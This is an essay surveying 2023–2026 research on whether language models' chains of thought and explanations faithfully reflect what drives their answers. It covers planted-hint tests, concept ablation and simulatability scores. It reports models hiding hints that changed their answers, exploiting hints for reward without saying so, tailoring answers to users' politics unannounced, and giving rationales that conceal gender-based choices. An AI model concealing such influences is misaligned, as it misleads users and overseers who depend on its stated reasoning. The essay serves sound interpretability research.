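Agreement between internal states is no better evidence of causation than agreement between texts. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared a model's internal states just before the answer in two runs, one with reasoning and one without. They used a sparse autoencoder to break each state into many features, only a few of which are active at a time, and treated these features as concepts. They then removed the features active in both runs and measured how much the answer's probability fell (Δp).

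Across five models and four datasets, removing the shared concepts lowered the probability far more than removing the same number of other active concepts. But the amount of overlap hardly predicted how much the probability fell. Among cases with an above-median effect, 53% had above-median overlap, compared with about 50% expected by chance.

The experiment shows that the shared concepts support the answer, but not that the written reasoning activated them. Both runs include the question, which could activate the same concepts directly. Wang and colleagues also included only cases where the model gave the same answer with and without reasoning. In those cases, the model is most likely to be able to reach the answer either directly from the question or through the written reasoning.

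Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, proposes comparing the routes under six conditions: a baseline, a change to the meaning of the written reasoning, a change to the internal states, a matched control for each of these changes, and extra computation alone. The controls are important because richer reasoning text also gives a model more tokens in which to compute.

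Wang used this framework to compare methods based on written reasoning, internal states and extra computation, with each method using the same amount of compute. In the last column, a positive number means the model did better when only its text was corrupted than when only its internal states were.

| Task | Best type of method | Lead in accuracy | Internal states against text |
|---|---|---|---|
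| GSM8K-Platinum (school mathematics) | Internal states | 1.9 points | +4.9 |
| HotpotQA (questions needing several documents) | Written reasoning | 2.3 points | −1.9 |
| MATH (competition problems) | Extra computation | 3.4 points | – |
| HumanEval+ (programming) | No clear winner | 0.6 points | – |

Written reasoning also had the larger effect on artificial tasks that made the visible steps part of the computation. In the HotpotQA system, the written plan controlled which documents the model retrieved, so corrupting the plan changed the information available for the answer. This resembles the program-and-interpreter designs, where the text matters because another component acts on it. Disabling the relevant internal states in the HotpotQA system still lowered performance by 5.0 points more than a sham intervention did.

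The paper's title is broader than these results. Wang presents internal states as the default explanation for ordinary tasks, with exceptions such as HotpotQA. But written words can affect a later answer only by changing internal states, so a strong effect from those states does not rule out an effect from the words. On GSM8K-Platinum, the model did better with corrupted text than with disabled states, which would also happen if it repaired the text as it read.

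## Does a rationale that causes the answer also explain it truly?

Editing the reasoning shows whether a rationale affects the answer, but not whether the rationale names the influences that mattered or lets a reader predict what the model will do with a slightly different input.

In the film review about Iran, a rationale that cites disappointment can determine the negative label even if the word "Iran" led the model to write that rationale. A reader would then wrongly expect the same label for a review of a film about Hawaii. Another model might answer first and then write "Reviews that mention Iran are usually negative". That sentence would have no effect on the answer, but it would identify the real influence and help the reader predict the label correctly.

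### Planted hints

Researchers rarely know what influenced a model's answer, so some of them plant an influence and check whether the reasoning mentions it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, traces the method to Turpin and colleagues, who showed in 2023 that biasing features in a prompt, such as a suggested answer, changed models' answers without appearing in their reasoning. Young's version has four steps:

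1. Ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer, say C.
2. Ask it again with a hint towards a randomly chosen wrong option, for example that a Stanford professor believes the answer is B.
3. Keep only the cases in which the answer changes to the hinted option.
4. Check whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

With H for the hint, R for the reasoning and Y for the answer, the hint can act through the reasoning (H→R→Y) or directly (H→Y). On either route, the reasoning may or may not mention it:

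| Route | Reasoning that mentions the hint | Reasoning that omits the hint |
|---|---|---|
| H→R→Y | "The professor says B, so I choose B" | A false premise that makes B look right |
| H→Y | "The professor says B, but I get C", followed by the answer B | Correct steps towards C, followed by the answer B |

The answer depends entirely on the false premise in the top row. Correcting the premise would change the answer back to C, and deleting the hint while keeping the reasoning would leave the answer at B. Yet the model wrote the premise because of the hint, which does not appear in the reasoning. A bottleneck would not expose the hint's influence, because the hint acts before the model writes the reasoning.

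Real hints seem to affect answers by both routes, as the mediation results showed. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) adds evidence from 100 questions asked with and without a cue. The model switched to the suggested answer on 58 questions, already gave it without the cue on 37, and did not adopt it on five. The cue sharply reduced the number of written steps that affected the answer, even when the model would have given that answer anyway. The number hardly changed on the five questions where the model did not adopt the suggested answer.

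### How often the reasoning acknowledges the hint

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the test to reasoning models in 2025, using six kinds of hint. According to Young, when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. When reinforcement learning led models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

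Young repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight reasoning models and 498 questions. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. By this measure, the models acknowledged 69.7% of the hints that had changed their answers. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained little of the variation.

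DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice its earlier rate. Young suggests three reasons: the new hints were more explicit, the model may have changed since the first test, and the new judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgments. The choice of judge clearly matters. A second method first searched for telltale words such as "professor" and sent only the remaining cases to a panel of language models:

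| Hint | Answers changed | Acknowledged, Claude's judgement | Acknowledged, word search and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer before | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The answer appears in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| The answer comes from unauthorised access | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

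The reasoning nearly always mentioned the professor, but Claude found that it relied on the professor's opinion in only about half of the cases. In many of the others, the model presumably mentioned the opinion and then gave other reasons for the same answer, so a reader would know about the hint but not that it had been decisive.

The sixth hint, which moved the wrong answer to the top of the list, changed only 186 answers. The table omits it because it adds no text that the reasoning could cite. For the other five, 3,115 of 29,880 hinted runs, or about 10%, were unacknowledged cases. Some of these may not be omissions, because Young asked each question only once without a hint, and a model whose answers vary between runs can switch to the hinted option by chance.

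A keyword search found acknowledgment of the hint in about 87.5% of reasoning texts but 28.6% of final responses. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young interprets the gap as systematic suppression. A simpler explanation is that final responses are short and leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, a user who reads only the response usually learns nothing about the hint.

Ordinary chain of thought can do worse. In *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026), a user suggested a wrong answer by telling the model "I think the answer is X". After its last training stage, Tulu 3, which is not a reasoning model, followed the suggestion on 90% of arithmetic questions when it answered directly but on only 1% when it reasoned first. On knowledge questions, reasoning lowered the rate only from 96% to 65%. Across Tulu 3 and a similar model, 109 reasoning texts on knowledge questions ended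 in the user's wrong answer. A keyword search for references to the user's suggestion flagged two of them, but neither actually referred to it. So reasoning removed most of the suggestion's influence when the model could calculate the answer, but the text did not reveal the influence that remained on knowledge questions.

### Mentioning a cue and deciding to follow it

Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, counted how often the reasoning included an explicit decision to tailor the answer to the user's political views. This standard is stricter than checking for a mention of those views, because reasoning can include a mention and support the matching conclusion without including that decision.

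They tested 15 open-weight models with up to 1.6 trillion parameters. In one scenario, the model discussed a county-board vote on resettling Afghan refugees and had information about whether the user was liberal or conservative. The information came either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call, and either as a plain summary or as raw material such as emails. If C is the share of answers that follow the preference and V is the share of those answers whose reasoning states the decision, the rate of unreported following is

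U = C(1 − V)

For example, if half of the answers follow the preference and the reasoning states the decision in 60% of those, U is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20.

All 15 models stated the decision less often when the preference came through a tool instead of the user's message, with drops ranging from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. They also stated it less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material. More reasoning did not reliably help, since higher reasoning effort lowered U for both GPT-OSS models but produced no clear drop for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

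Some of the pattern may be coincidence. Each scenario appeared with both preferences, so a model that ignored the user's preference when taking sides would match it about half the time. The actual rate was 58% for plain summaries in the user's message and 43% for raw material from tools. Gema and colleagues excluded cases in which the model took a firm position without any cue, but some of the remaining matches could still be accidental, and in those the model would have no decision to follow the cue to report. Accidental matches may make up a larger share of the tool results, where the cue seems to have had less influence.

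### Does explaining first help?

*Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) argues that an explanation is more faithful by design when the model predicts from it alone, but an ordinary language model that explains first can still use the question when it answers.

*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* compared the two orders across 75 models from 13 families. It used a random version of Atanasova and colleagues' word-insertion test, with 20,000 insertions each for e-SNLI, ECQA and ComVE. For each insertion, it recorded whether the answer changed and whether the new explanation contained the inserted word.

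One score is the correlation between whether an inserted word changed the answer and whether the explanation mentions it, but this depends heavily on how often insertions change the answer. Suppose explanations mention 80% of the words that changed the answer and 20% of the others. If half of 1,000 insertions changed the answer, the correlation is 0.60. If only 20 did, it falls to 0.21, although the explanations are no less informative. Such changes are rare in practice. On ComVE, only 1.4% of insertions changed the answer of Qwen 2.5 72B.

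The paper's second score, F-AUROC, avoids this problem by using only the two mention rates. The rates are measured under five instructions about length, from "very concise" to "very comprehensive", and the score is the area under the resulting curve. A score of 0.5 means mentions carry no information about which words mattered, and 1 means they separate the words that mattered from the rest perfectly. With the single pair of rates above, the score would be (1 + 0.8 − 0.2)/2 = 0.80 in both cases.

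Explaining first typically did not raise accuracy, and it did not improve faithfulness. The researchers suggest that the models could answer these questions without reasoning in advance, so their performance did not depend on the explanation. If so, the result provides little evidence about problems that a model has to work out in writing.

An average over tasks can also hide opposite effects. In their earlier experiments with Llama 2, Siegel and colleagues measured the correlation between how far an inserted word shifted the model's probabilities and whether the explanation mentioned it:

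| Model | e-SNLI, answer first | e-SNLI, explanation first | ECQA, answer first | ECQA, explanation first | ComVE, answer first | ComVE, explanation first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.245 | 0.141 | 0.047 | 0.065 | 0.040 | 0.125 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.227 | 0.189 | 0.055 | 0.036 | 0.036 | 0.201 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.411 | 0.304 | 0.083 | 0.038 | 0.172 | 0.238 |

Explaining first lowered the score on e-SNLI and raised it on ComVE at every model size. It also lowered the largest model's accuracy on e-SNLI by 10.6 points.

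Both papers count only literal mentions of a word or its stem, so an explanation that used a synonym would fail, while one that called the word irrelevant would pass. Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) found in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* that faithfulness measures can disagree substantially about which explanations are best, so other measures might rank the two orders differently.

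Elbakian and Carton (2025), in *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning*, compared the orders for quoted evidence. GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro labelled documents from five datasets and quoted the passages that supported the label, either before or after giving it. The paper's summary states that order does not matter, which holds for Gemini. For GPT-4, however, it reports significant differences on three datasets, and answering first was more accurate on all of them:

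- reading comprehension (MultiRC), 89.7% against 86.1%;
- scientific claims (SciFact), 87.0% against 83.3%;
- health claims (HealthFC), 83.5% against 78.3%.

The figures for quoting first exclude documents from which the model produced no valid quotation, including 46 of the 300 health documents, so the figures for the two orders may not cover quite the same cases. The comparison shows that quoting first can make the labels slightly less accurate, but it doesn't show which order produces quotations that better reflect the decision.

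### Predicting the model's next answer

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* measures how much a model's explanation helps other models predict its answers to altered questions. In one task, the model judges whether a patient has heart disease, and five other models predict its answer for a second patient who differs in one or two features. The experiment covers 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions from seven datasets on health, business and ethics.

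The score, normalised simulatability gain (NSG), is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For Qwen 3 32B, this is (0.814 − 0.712)/(1 − 0.712), or about 0.36, so the explanations removed roughly a third of the prediction errors. The last column below shows how often an explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer:

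| Model explained | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | NSG | All five misled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% | 7.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

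GPT-5.2 gave a misleading explanation in a traffic dilemma where going straight would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. It went straight, citing the principle of not taking active measures, but when the researchers swapped the genders, it swerved into the men. Of the seven datasets, explanations improved predictions least on moral dilemmas, with an average gain of 6.0%, compared with 42.8% for diabetes. For Gemma 3 12B, explanations made predictions on moral dilemmas worse, with a gain of −30.4%.

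Most of the gain does not depend on the model explaining itself. The researchers replaced each explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer, and the substitutes produced 88% to 95% of the original gain, depending on the family. The model's own explanations were consistently better, but by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. Part of the gain came from correcting predictors that predicted a change in the answer too often. When the answer had stayed the same, gpt-oss-20b predicted a change in 35.4% of cases without the explanation and in 18.2% with it.

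Whether a text came before or after the answer also did not determine how useful it was for prediction. The researchers randomly varied the order of the answer and the explanation, so some explanations came too late to affect the answer. For the Qwen 3 models, they also compared the explanations in the final response with the chain of thought. The explanations were consistently more useful for prediction, although the chain of thought was better placed to cause the answer. The chain of thought averaged 722 words and the explanations 135, which may have made the important factors harder to find in the chain of thought. In Young's experiment, by contrast, the reasoning was far more likely than the response to mention a hint. A short explanation can therefore be a better guide to the main factors but omit an influence that the longer text mentions.

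### Is it enough that an explanation predicts?

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* treats predicting what a model will do as the purpose of an explanation. It also argues that planted hints will stop being informative as better models stop being swayed by them. They were still informative in Young's experiment, where the average hint changed between 20% and 45% of answers, depending on the model. But the argument for prediction does not depend on other tests failing. A doctor who reads that a model gives great weight to age mainly needs to know what it will do with an older patient, and a justification written after the decision can meet that need.

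However, an explanation can predict well without describing the process behind the answer. The substitute explanations were nearly as useful, although they came from models with no access to that process. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* offers a reason. If a task has one natural solution, a capable model will probably use it, and a model trained to sound plausible will probably describe it, so the explanation can match the process even if the model is not reporting on its own process. That match is least reliable when the model decides on grounds that people would reject.

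*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) is more sceptical of self-explanations, arguing that language models cannot observe the process that generates their outputs. The small advantage of self-explanations over substitutes counts against the strongest form of this claim, as do Guo and colleagues' experiments in training models to describe their own behaviour. The paper also argues that a faithful explanation requires keeping the decision separate from the explaining, because asking for an explanation can change the decision. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* calls for the opposite, a decision that depends only on the explanation. The first paper is concerned with reporting a decision without changing it, and the second with building a decision from stated reasons.

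Whether the rationale caused the decision matters most to someone who wants to contest or correct that decision, because correcting a justification written afterwards does not change the decision. But a rationale that causes the decision can still be incomplete, as the invented argument for the professor's answer illustrates.

A rationale may not need to cause a decision, or explain it truly, to help a reader check it. Elbakian and Carton give the example of a moderation system that removes a comment for a "personal attack" and quotes as evidence a swear word used to praise a restaurant's barbecue. A reader can reject that decision whether or not the quotation caused it. How well this works depends on the task. On scientific claims, the overlap between GPT-4's quotations and human-marked evidence had an F1 of 0.76 when the label was right and 0.11 when it was wrong, so poor evidence strongly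 suggested an error. On health claims, the scores were 0.37 and 0.29, a difference that would hardly help a reader spot an error.

To find out whether a rationale has left out an influence, an investigator has to change that influence and see whether the answer changes. GPT-5.2's stated principle didn't suggest that gender mattered, but the model's answer changed when the researchers swapped the genders. The swap needs repeating because one pair of answers can differ by chance, and it can only test an influence that someone already suspects.
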